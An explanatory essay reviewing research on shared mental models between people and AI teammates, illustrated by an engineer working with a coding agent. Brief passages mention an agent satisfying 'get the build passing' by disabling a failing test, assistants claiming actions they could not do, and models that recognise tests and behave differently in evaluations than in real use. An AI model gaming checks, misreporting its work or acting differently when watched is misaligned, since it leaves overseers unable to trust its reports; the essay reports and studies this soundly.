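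Defenders of the interactive view could answer that the studies behind those figures measured behaviour crudely. A rating of how well a team communicated leaves out who told whom what, and when, so a measure of knowledge may pick up some of the interaction that the rating missed. To settle this, researchers would have to record the interaction in detail and measure members' knowledge in the same teams.

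The two views agree on more than their proponents suggest. In the original flight-simulator study, similar mental models helped teams only by improving team process, the way the partners worked with each other. Likewise, a coding agent's detailed profile of an engineer cannot help her if the agent works and reports to her exactly as it would to anyone else.

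## Shared mental models when a teammate is a machine

The second premise is that the benefits of shared mental models carry over to teams in which some members are machines. An early test used the kind of three-person drone crew in which Cooke and her co-authors had watched people get better at passing information to one another. Researchers replaced one person with a synthetic teammate, a program that exchanged messages with the two humans in restricted English. According to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee, the program communicated successfully but failed to coordinate. It didn't anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, and the crew took longer to deal with its targets. The humans also adopted the program's habits, and eventually coordination broke down across the whole crew.

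The program lacked the knowledge of its teammates that the theory says a member needs, so this failure does not refute the premise. It suggests that one member without such knowledge can make the others perform worse. Language models have since made the restricted English unnecessary, but writing fluent messages is a different skill from anticipating what a teammate needs.

### What people need from a machine teammate

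Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues set out the requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They started from how people carry out joint work and asked what a machine would have to do to take part. Four of their requirements matter most here, and the engineer and her coding agent can illustrate them:

- Each side accepts a basic agreement, usually unspoken, to work towards the common goal and to keep coordination from breaking down. An agent that cannot finish the repair has to report this instead of stopping silently.
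- Each side is predictable to the other. The engineer can tell roughly which files the agent will change, and the agent can tell that she is about to undo her last edit.
- Each side can redirect the other, which Klein and colleagues call directability. She can stop the agent halfway and put the payment module off limits, and it can ask her to wait for a test result.
- Both sides maintain common ground, meaning what they both take for granted and take each other to take for granted. If "the build" means the release build to her and her local copy to the agent, they will talk past each other.

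Klein and colleagues also noticed that these requirements can conflict. A machine that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict, so improving the machine's model of the user can make the user's model of the machine less accurate. If the agent has learned to shorten its reports when the engineer seems busy, she can no longer assume that a short report means nothing went wrong.

### How a machine can hold its half

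People and machines store information so differently that it isn't obvious what it would mean for them to share a mental model. Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Bas Vermeulen avoided this difficulty in *Shared Mental Models: A Conceptual Analysis* (2010) by defining two team members as sharing a model to the extent that they give the same answers to the relevant questions about the task and the team. This definition applies equally to people and machines because it doesn't depend on how each member stores the model.

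Suppose ten questions matter for the release, such as who may merge a change and whether a failed payment test should delay the release. If the engineer and the agent agree on eight, their model is 80% shared. This figure depends on which questions the researcher includes. Dropping one of the two they disagree on would raise it to 89% without any change in the team.

Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) note in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* that Jonker and colleagues wanted to measure only the similarity of mental models, not their accuracy. By this standard, a mistaken belief still counts as shared if both sides hold it.

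Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), in *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams*, examined what a robot would have to store. Their design has explicit entries for things such as goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs, along with rules for updating them as the work proceeds. In the engineer's case, one entry might be that she believes her last change broke the build. Under one rule, when she opens a report, the agent would record that she knows what it says. If the report blames the outside library, a second rule would remove the entry for her mistaken belief. Rules like these are easy to inspect, but they can fail when their assumptions are wrong. The first rule assumes that she reads any report she opens, and people often open reports without reading them.

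Andrews and colleagues object that the 2017 framework by Scheutz and colleagues treats a shared mental model as something one teammate can have. In the original theory, it is a relation between teammates that exists only where their knowledge overlaps. A robot may have a detailed model of what a person knows, but the framework has no procedure for checking that model against what the person actually knows.

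Andrews and colleagues propose that each teammate's model comes from prior knowledge, the task itself, the people who designed the system, and the other teammates. In their account, the person's and the machine's models converge as they work together, and the shared model consists of the parts that lead both to expect the same things. The designers influence both models because they may write the machine's entire model and also train the person who will use the machine.

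This account is hard to test because researchers cannot measure the person's model and the machine's model in the same way. Questioning a person can change that person's model. For example, Andrews and colleagues note that asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make the operator more sceptical. Measuring the machine's model requires different methods, so any comparison of the two models also reflects differences between the methods. In 2022 Andrews and colleagues concluded that no one had yet quantitatively linked any version of the idea to better performance in human-AI teams.

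### Experiments with mixed teams

In one of the studies behind that verdict, from 2020, Felix Gervits and colleagues built the 2017 framework into several robots and had people work with them on a virtual task. They claimed the first empirical support for shared mental models in human-agent teams. Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, including Scheutz, write in a follow-up, *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, that the team as a whole was more effective when the robots had shared mental models than when they lacked them.

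The robots shared their models with one another, however, and nobody measured what the people thought. Gervits and colleagues also compared robots with the architecture to robots without it, so they could not show that more sharing led to better results. The experiment is good evidence that people benefit when the machines they work with keep each other informed, but it provides little evidence about whether a person and a machine benefit from understanding the task in the same way.

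*Let's Think Together!* (2022), by Beau Schelble and colleagues, studied teams of three handling simulated emergencies, with zero, one or two AI agents per team. The similarity of members' mental models was much less consistent in the mixed teams than in the all-human ones, and people felt that they shared less understanding with agents than with other people. People whose teammates were both agents trusted the agents less. Shared understanding still developed over repeated rounds in mixed teams, as it did in human ones, and it helped when members stated their goals explicitly.

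*Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a model to which a person and an AI both contributed. Forty students and an image-recognition system labelled pictures of things such as dogs, barrels and sailboats. The researchers had degraded every picture, for instance by blurring it or by rotating and cropping it. The system handled some kinds of damage much better than others.

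Each side listed the kinds of picture that the student ought to handle. The students relied on their experience, and the system calculated its list from past accuracy. The software merged the two lists after every 30 pictures. The merging rule that worked better kept the features that the two descriptions shared. For example, if the student listed pictures that were both rotated and cropped, and the system listed pictures that were both rotated and noisy, the merged list assigned all rotated pictures to the student. If the descriptions shared no features, the software used the student's.

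The students first labelled 120 pictures alone. They then labelled 180 with the AI, using only their own list to divide the work, and another 180 using the merged list. The teams were more accurate with the merged list than with the student's own, and they spent nearly 25% less time on each picture than when students could see the AI's labels but had no list. The AI had mislabelled one kind of heavily altered picture so often that seeing its labels made students less accurate than working alone. Using a list reduced this harm.

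Every student went through the phases in the same order, so by the last phase they had already labelled 180 pictures with the AI. He and colleagues ran a pilot to check that practice would not affect the results, but the students may still have learned more about where the AI fails. The merged list is also a narrow kind of shared model. It lists who is good at what, so it is closer to transactive memory than to matching knowledge of the task.

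He and colleagues scored each list by its overlap with the best possible division of labour, using the same formula Lim and Klein applied to soldiers' networks. The score therefore measures accuracy, and the merged lists scored higher than the students' own.

Accuracy matters more than agreement when the machine is sometimes wrong. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online studies of 90 people each. Participants played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a fixed script presented as an AI. Everyone saw charts of the proposed landing, and some also saw the background conditions the AI supposedly relied on (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry).

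In the first study the adviser was always right. Before hearing its verdict, people who had seen the background reached the same judgment about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for the others. In the second study the adviser was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. When it was wrong, people who had seen the background followed it less often, though still in roughly 40% of those cases, and they reported more mental effort.

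The scripted adviser had no model of the person, so these studies test only the person's model. They still show why a high similarity score can be a bad sign when the machine is often wrong.

### Noticing when teammates disagree

A machine may also help a team by detecting that its human members no longer understand things in the same way. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) describes ToMCAT, a program built to do this in a search-and-rescue game set in Minecraft. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building and left numbered markers near rooms to show one another what was inside. Two players had a key in which marker 1 meant no victims and marker 2 meant ordinary victims. The third player's key swapped these meanings, and nobody warned the players that their keys might differ. ToMCAT had to infer which player had the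 different key.

It tracked which victims came into each player's view and which markers the player then placed. To see how this helps, suppose that players follow their own key 90% of the time. At the start, each player has a one-in-three chance of holding the odd key. Player 3 then finds a victim and puts down marker 1. The probability of that is 0.9 if player 3 has the odd key and 0.1 if someone else does. The chance that player 3 has it therefore rises to:

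0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

ToMCAT learned such rates from data. It also estimated which key the team as a whole had adopted, because players may abandon their own key once the team settles on another.

In tests on 52 games, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further games it scored 41% and human observers scored 33%, a difference of about one game. Soares and colleagues call ToMCAT's performance comparable to that of the humans, who did no better than chance on those games. ToMCAT mostly failed when players hardly used the markers or gave them their own meaning, such as marking rooms blocked by rubble.

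The program also knew in advance that exactly one player had a different key. An assistant in a real team would not know how many people were mistaken, or about what. Soares and colleagues did not test whether correcting the false belief would have helped the team, so the benefit of such a system is still a hypothesis.

### Language-model agents and work that changes

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies of people working with autonomous agents, published between 2007 and 2024. Most looked at how teams divide roles and coordinate. Far fewer looked at how teams form or how they improve over the long run, although a software project can last for years, unlike a search-and-rescue game that ends after 15 minutes.

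Newer work has begun to study agents that take the initiative and projects that last for months. In a position paper, Kurt Luther and his co-authors (2026) draw on their study of AI agents that intervened unprompted in small teams working under time pressure. The agents repeatedly caused problems through the content, timing and position of their interventions. Luther and his co-authors argue that designers have to support the processes that make teamwork possible, including trust, shared mental models and transactive memory, as well as good task performance.

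*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when work changes but the documents describing it do not. It uses the term "coordination continuity" for the ability to keep a workable basis for acting together, and describes three teams that struggled with it.

The first was a group of scientists whose agent asked them questions one at a time before it wrote any analysis code. Three members gave different answers to one question, and had not realised that they disagreed. The questions helped the scientists reach a common view, but the record left out much of the discussion behind it. People and agents who picked up the work later could see what the team had decided but often not why.

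The seven machine-learning researchers and managers in the second team often believed they were pursuing the same objective when they understood it in subtly different ways, and they tended to find out only at the next meeting. ToMCAT was meant to detect this kind of divergence, but here there was no fixed pair of keys to choose between. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

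The third team, Lindley and colleagues themselves, kept its goals, plans and the transcripts of 186 meetings in a store that its agents could read. The agents consulted the written goals first, even when the team had changed its mind in a meeting without updating them.

The same could easily happen to the engineer. Suppose a project file gives Friday as the release date, and on Wednesday the customer agrees on the phone to wait a week. She and the agent would have given the same deadline on Tuesday but different ones by Thursday, and the agent might choose a quick, risky repair to meet a date that no longer matters. A score like the one from Jonker and colleagues' definition is therefore valid only for the moment when it is measured.

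Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which team members build a shared understanding, act on it, gradually come to understand things differently and have to rebuild it. Since constant checking would take too much effort, they suggest rebuilding before steps that would be hard to undo or would spread a mistake, such as handing work to someone else. The advice is sensible, but it comes from three small cases, one of them their own, and they have not tested it.

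They also cite two results that suggest why stored documents are not enough. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that adding context files to code repositories raised the cost of running coding agents and generally did not make them more successful. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) found that language models use fewer clarifying questions and other ways of establishing common ground than people do, and that their replies seem to presume common ground instead. Stored context seems to help when it contains something the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere, as the past sessions in *ToM-SWE* do.

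### Teammate or tool

Some researchers think it is a mistake to call a machine a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people expect of a teammate, so people will not trust robots as they trust one another. They thought designers should build robots that complement people rather than replace them.

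The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes the related argument in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, and that it obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the coding agent ships a fault that charges customers twice, the engineer, her employer and perhaps the company that runs the agent will have to answer for it, rather than the agent itself.

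The National Academies committee replied to such objections that a teammate is any member with its own role who depends on the others, and that the word does not imply that the machine is humanlike, equal to people or free from their control. The committee also considered it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. It preferred to compare them to animals, which make good teams with people. A search dog knows nothing about missing-person cases, but it and its handler can each predict what the other will do. The committee called this a theory of behaviour, as opposed to a theory of mind, and acknowledged that nobody yet knows how much a team can achieve with an AI that has only a theory of behaviour.

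If a team needs only predictability, a machine's lack of a stake in the outcome is no obstacle to the second premise. A machine can be predictable and easy to redirect without caring about the outcome. The benefits in He and colleagues' experiment did not depend on the image-recognition system wanting the labels to be right.

Besides predictability, Klein and colleagues required each party to help keep coordination from breaking down. Among people, this often depends on having something to lose. A colleague who would share the blame for a failed release has a reason to mention that the slow tests never ran, even if no rule requires it. An agent will mention it only if its training or instructions lead it to. The assistants in O'Brien and colleagues' logs often replied as if they had done things they could not do. An engineer who thinks of her agent as a teammate, and so expects it to report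 skipped tests, may have a less accurate model of it than one who thinks of it as a tool and checks the test log.

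## The person's model of the AI

The third premise is that people and AI systems can form accurate models of each other. To be accurate, the engineer's model of her coding agent has to cover what it is trying to do, what it knows and where it fails.

The agent's goal matters because the same instruction can lead to very different work. If a developer asks it to get the build passing, it can fix the cause or disable the failing test, and both would satisfy the request. She can judge which is more likely from how it has handled similar requests, without deciding whether it has a mind. Its knowledge is easier to check, at least in part. She should be able to find out from the documentation which files it can read, but not whether it has considered that a customer has agreed to wait a week.

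Nobody can give the engineer a complete list of the agent's failures. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) notes that even developers have to test an AI system to find out what it has learned, and proposes that they share the results with users as "behavior descriptions" of how the system performs on particular groups of cases. A useful description for the engineer might be that the agent often makes mistakes in concurrent code, where several processes run at once and can interfere with one another.

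Understanding more about how an AI system works may not make people better at catching its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, a 2026 experiment, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Before writing, some read about what the assistant does and others read about how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Perhaps knowing the mechanism made them more comfortable with the assistant without helping them see which suggestions to check. The study was small and covered only one task.

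### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defined an AI's error boundary as a function that takes a case x and the AI's answer h(x), and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if it is wrong:

f: (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

A person's mental model of the boundary is a similar function, m, which returns "true" for the cases in which they trust the AI:

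m: x′ → {true, false}

Here x′ stands for the features of the case that the person can see. When m and f disagree, the person will either accept a wrong answer or override a right one. Some disagreement may be unavoidable, because x′ can leave out something that matters. For example, if the agent fails on files that are too long for it to process at once, and the engineer never sees the file lengths, its failures will look random to her.

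Bansal and colleagues thought that parsimony and low stochasticity make a boundary easier to learn. Parsimony is how simply someone can describe the boundary. "Wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is more parsimonious than "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and for old patients with high blood pressure". A boundary has low stochasticity if its description cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones. In this respect, an AI that is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure is easier to work with than one that is wrong about 90% of them.

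They tested both properties with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours came down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so players could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

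On average, players did learn. One of them faced a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped trusting Marvin on those, but she kept making mistakes on small blue ones. She then learned to override Marvin on the blue ones, but made a mistake on a red one again. It took her about 45 rounds to consistently distrust Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour.

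Players scored higher when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two were needed. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns. Stochastic errors also made learning harder. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem category and never wrong elsewhere, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong on 85% of that category and 15% of everything else, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

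The last result may partly reflect the payoffs. With a 15% error rate outside the problem category, accepting Marvin's answer there earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. A cautious player might reasonably have given up on Marvin altogether. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who had tried and failed, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

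The conclusion that simple, consistent errors are easier to learn is still plausible. Teams using equally accurate AI systems can perform differently, so Bansal and colleagues recommended that developers sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system whose errors people can predict better.

### When an update moves the errors

Suppose the agent writes 100 patches and gets 90 right. The ten it gets wrong are the ten that involve concurrency code. The engineer has learned that the agent fails on concurrency code, so she decides for herself on those ten patches and accepts the rest. She gets eight of the ten right, so together they get 90 + 8 = 98 patches right.

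Then the company updates the agent. It now gets 93 patches right, including all the concurrency code, but its seven errors are all in code where she has learned to trust it. If she keeps her old habit, she accepts 83 good patches and seven bad ones, and still decides the ten concurrency patches herself, getting two wrong. The team's score falls to 83 + 8 = 91.

| Situation | Agent alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
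| Before the update, she decides on concurrency code | 90% | 98% |
| After the update, she keeps the same habit | 93% | 91% |
| After the update, she accepts every patch | 93% | 93% |
| After the update, she learns the new boundary | 93% | 98.6% |

The last row assumes that the seven new errors form a category she can recognise, such as database code, and that she is right 80% of the time there too. Even then, the team loses seven points while she learns and eventually ends up only 0.6 points better off than before the update. If the new errors are scattered, she has no boundary to learn, and her best option may be to accept everything or check everything.

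In a companion 2019 paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but worsen its team's performance in this way. They measured an update's backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 83/90, or about 92%. They suggested training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right.

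A compatible update lets the engineer keep her habits, but does not by itself improve the team's performance. Suppose the update had instead fixed three of the ten concurrency patches and changed nothing else. The agent would again reach 93%, with perfect compatibility, but the team would stay at 98% because she would still be deciding on concurrency code herself. The team can benefit from better concurrency patches only if she can tell which ones to accept.

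### Judging a system from a few answers

Marvin's players saw one kind of task repeatedly and learned immediately whether they had been right. People who use a general-purpose AI system usually see it do a few things and guess how well it will do others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function.

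People can misjudge a more capable system more than a less capable one, and so get more wrong answers from it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three kinds of problem, and if they use it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong. Someone who correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers.

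To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in areas such as law, mathematics and logic. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed regular patterns, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would lead to a change. Its predictions suggest that people change their estimate more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%.

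Vafa and colleagues then used this small model to simulate people's beliefs about eight larger ones. For each question they calculated a score:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the larger model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the predicted belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A higher α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

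OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). The much smaller Alpaca scored lowest at 50% (0.466) and highest at 99% (0.392). Vafa and colleagues concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident.

This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to simulated people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, which was roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues also scaled the scores separately for each model, so making fewer mistakes barely helped GPT-4's score at this threshold. The result does show that people who had seen one answer were no better at spotting a strong model's failures than a weak model's.

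Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 participants each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Kelly and colleagues had chosen human and AI partners with similar real scores on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for human and AI partners came from what people believed about AI.

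Participants who never learned the real scores thought an AI partner would beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and a human partner by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores after every set revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally good human partners, and the weaker ones about 0.2 points higher.

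To see how these beliefs fitted together, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by a person's ability and a test's difficulty:

expected score = f(ability − difficulty)

Kelly and colleagues fitted a model to participants' estimates of their partners' scores to infer how capable participants thought their partners were. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single overall ability, so people did form some idea of an AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they thought an AI's abilities in different topics were much more strongly correlated than a person's, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This "general intelligence" bias, as the researchers call it, led participants to underestimate how much the AI's scores differed between topics.

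This bias might lead the engineer to expect good concurrency code from the agent because it writes good database code, although she would not assume this about a human colleague. However, the participants were not experts and saw only four sets per topic. They did the study in January 2023, when most people had little experience with such systems. An engineer who reads the same agent's patches every day has a better chance of learning where it is weak.

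Kelly's participants generalised across topics more readily than Vafa's did across questions. This may be because Kelly's participants saw a score on 12 questions, which is much stronger evidence than the single answer Vafa's saw. The survey by Vafa and colleagues also measured only changes in belief, so someone who already expected an AI to be good at everything would have shown little change.

### Reading an AI's confidence

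A person who doesn't know where an AI fails might still notice when its confidence in an answer is low. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people and three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For each question, they calculated the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct. Participants saw only the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

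A useful measure of confidence should usually be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

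In a second experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants were least confident when they saw only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". If the same is true of coding agents, a detailed report on a patch may reassure the engineer without giving her a better reason to accept it.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across the models' range of confidence, including many hard ones. The models got only about half right, so participants who expected ordinary performance would have seemed overconfident in them. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

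Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. They did this by keeping only the responses from the second experiment where wording and probability happened to match, and did not build a system that matched them live. Participants' estimates were more accurate in both respects for the responses that matched.

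Better estimates did not lead to better decisions either. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched. Most of them did not know the subjects well enough to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time on those questions. The engineer's score of 98% depended on her knowing that the agent was not good at concurrency code and on being good at it herself. A person who knows where an AI fails also needs a way to do better there, such as their own skill, a colleague or a test.

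### Agents, new models and tests

The models in these studies answered self-contained questions, whereas agents do longer work, often in groups. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who were building and using tools with several AI agents. The developers thought of the agents as teams with specialised roles, such as assistants or reviewers. They worried that errors would spread from one agent to the next and that agents would get stuck in loops.

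The error boundary of such a group can differ from that of any agent in it. If three agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the final result will be right only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the third is a good reviewer, the result could be better than any of them would achieve alone. Someone who sees only the finished work may not know which agent went wrong, so the developers wanted to trace errors back through the group.

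Research on how people learn these boundaries is at an early stage. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared patterns of AI error, meaning when and how an AI goes wrong. Sanchez and colleagues argue that agents may make mental models harder to form and to study, because agents are opaque, adapt, and act across a user's files, applications and the web. They plan a workshop in which researchers will try different methods of studying each other's mental models of the same coding agent.

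The boundary also becomes harder to learn as agents improve, because the engineer learns it from errors and a better agent makes fewer of them. If she reviews ten patches a day and 7% are wrong, she will see about seven errors in two weeks of work. If 1% are wrong, seeing that many will take her 14 weeks. She will be better off overall, but less able to predict the errors that remain. She may also learn of some only after customers complain, whereas Marvin's players got feedback in every round.

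By then the agent may be running on a different model. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, later that month, the two cheaper models described in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. OpenAI trained all three by similar methods, but they may still fail in different places. The engineer could therefore change the agent's error boundary herself by choosing a cheaper model for routine work.

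A natural response is to test each new model on old problems with known answers before relying on it. This would have shown her that the updated agent had started making mistakes in code she trusted. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models often suspect they are being tested, which makes tests a poorer guide to ordinary behaviour.

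*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results when the stated purpose was correct and worsened them when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose in their written reasoning.

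These were safety tests, so the results may not carry over to a trial of an agent's ability to write concurrency code. They still give the engineer a reason to make her trials look like her ordinary work and to record which patches later turn out to be wrong.

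## The AI's model of the person

The third premise also requires AI systems to form accurate models of people. A coding agent cannot observe what the engineer wants or believes, so it has to infer these things from what she types and does, records of earlier sessions, and what it has learned about people in general. Some researchers calculate which goal best explains a person's actions, and others train networks to predict behaviour. More recently, language models have turned out to pick up cues about their users from ordinary conversation without being designed to.

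### Working backwards from actions

Suppose the engineer tells the agent to "clean up this branch" (a separate line of work on the code). She may want it to remove unused code or to tidy the commit history, the record of her changes. Based on her earlier requests, the agent estimates a probability of 0.7 that she means the unused code and 0.3 that she means the history.

She then opens a list of unused files. The agent estimates that she would do this with probability 0.8 if she meant dead code and 0.2 if she meant the history. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

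P(dead code | opens list) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another in roughly this way. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do, and inverse planning starts from what someone did and works out the goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

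The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total for all possible goals, as in the example, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The 0.8 and 0.2 in the example are invented. Baker and colleagues calculated such numbers by assuming that people plan more or less rationally, so the more efficiently an action brings them to their goal, the more likely they are to take it. One setting controls how reliably people choose the best action. If the engineer often opens files for no particular reason, the two probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.45, and the same click would raise the chance that she means dead code only from 0.70 to 0.74.

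The same model can predict what she will do next by averaging over her possible goals. Suppose she would delete a file with probability 0.6 if she meant dead code and 0.05 if she meant the history. The agent should then expect a deletion with probability 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.55.

To test the theory, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended on what the dot could have done instead. If the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for the goal beyond the gap, because a dot heading there would have taken the shortcut.

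The best version of inverse planning allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, and its predictions correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.97. A version with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82. A simple rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96, so inverse planning added little for most paths. The simple rule failed mainly when the last move fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. In some of those cases, viewers rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule gave the two goals about equal ratings.

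These correlations show that inverse planning resembles the way people guess at goals, not that the guesses are right. The tested versions also assumed that the dot knew the whole maze, so its beliefs always matched the facts. An agent built like this could not represent the engineer's mistaken belief that her last change broke the build. If she undid the change, the agent would have to conclude that she no longer wanted the change. Baker and colleagues sketched an extension that infers beliefs as well as goals. Bayesian methods are still the mainstream way of handling uncertainty about other minds, according to *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026).

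A more practical difficulty is that someone has to list the possible goals. If the engineer wanted the agent to rename some files and that goal wasn't on the list, the agent would still divide all its confidence between two wrong goals, and her next few clicks might make it more confident in one of them.

### Learning to predict behaviour

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network, ToMnet, to try to avoid writing the goals and planning rules by hand. ToMnet learned to model other agents by observing many of them. One part condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that describe its character. Another condenses what the agent has done so far in the current episode, as a stand-in for its present state of mind. A third part uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. For the engineer, the character summary might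 reflect months of small, careful edits, and the current-episode summary might reflect that she has spent tonight reading the payment module.

The agents that ToMnet watched were simple programs that moved around an 11-by-11 grid and collected coloured objects. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object in a single past episode, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have been avoiding a longer route. ToMnet also separated some of the agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

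Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a grid version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent that could see only nearby squares passed its favourite object on the way to a place it had to visit first. When it arrived, the objects sometimes switched positions. If the switch happened out of its sight, the agent headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet was given the whole grid, yet it predicted that the agent would return to the old location, even when its training had included no switches. However, it wrongly predicted that distant switches would slightly affect the agents' behaviour.

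At this point ToMnet could predict what a mistaken agent would do but could not report the mistaken belief. To add this, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on the agents' own reports of where they believed the objects were. They acknowledged that this would not carry over easily to the real world, where nobody has such a complete record of what others believe. ToMnet's task was also easier than a coding agent's. The programs it modelled had much in common, and it observed everything that happened, whereas the engineer does much of her thinking away from the keyboard, where a coding agent can't observe it.

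### Practising with an imitation of people

Even a crude model of people may help an AI system cooperate with them better. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it.

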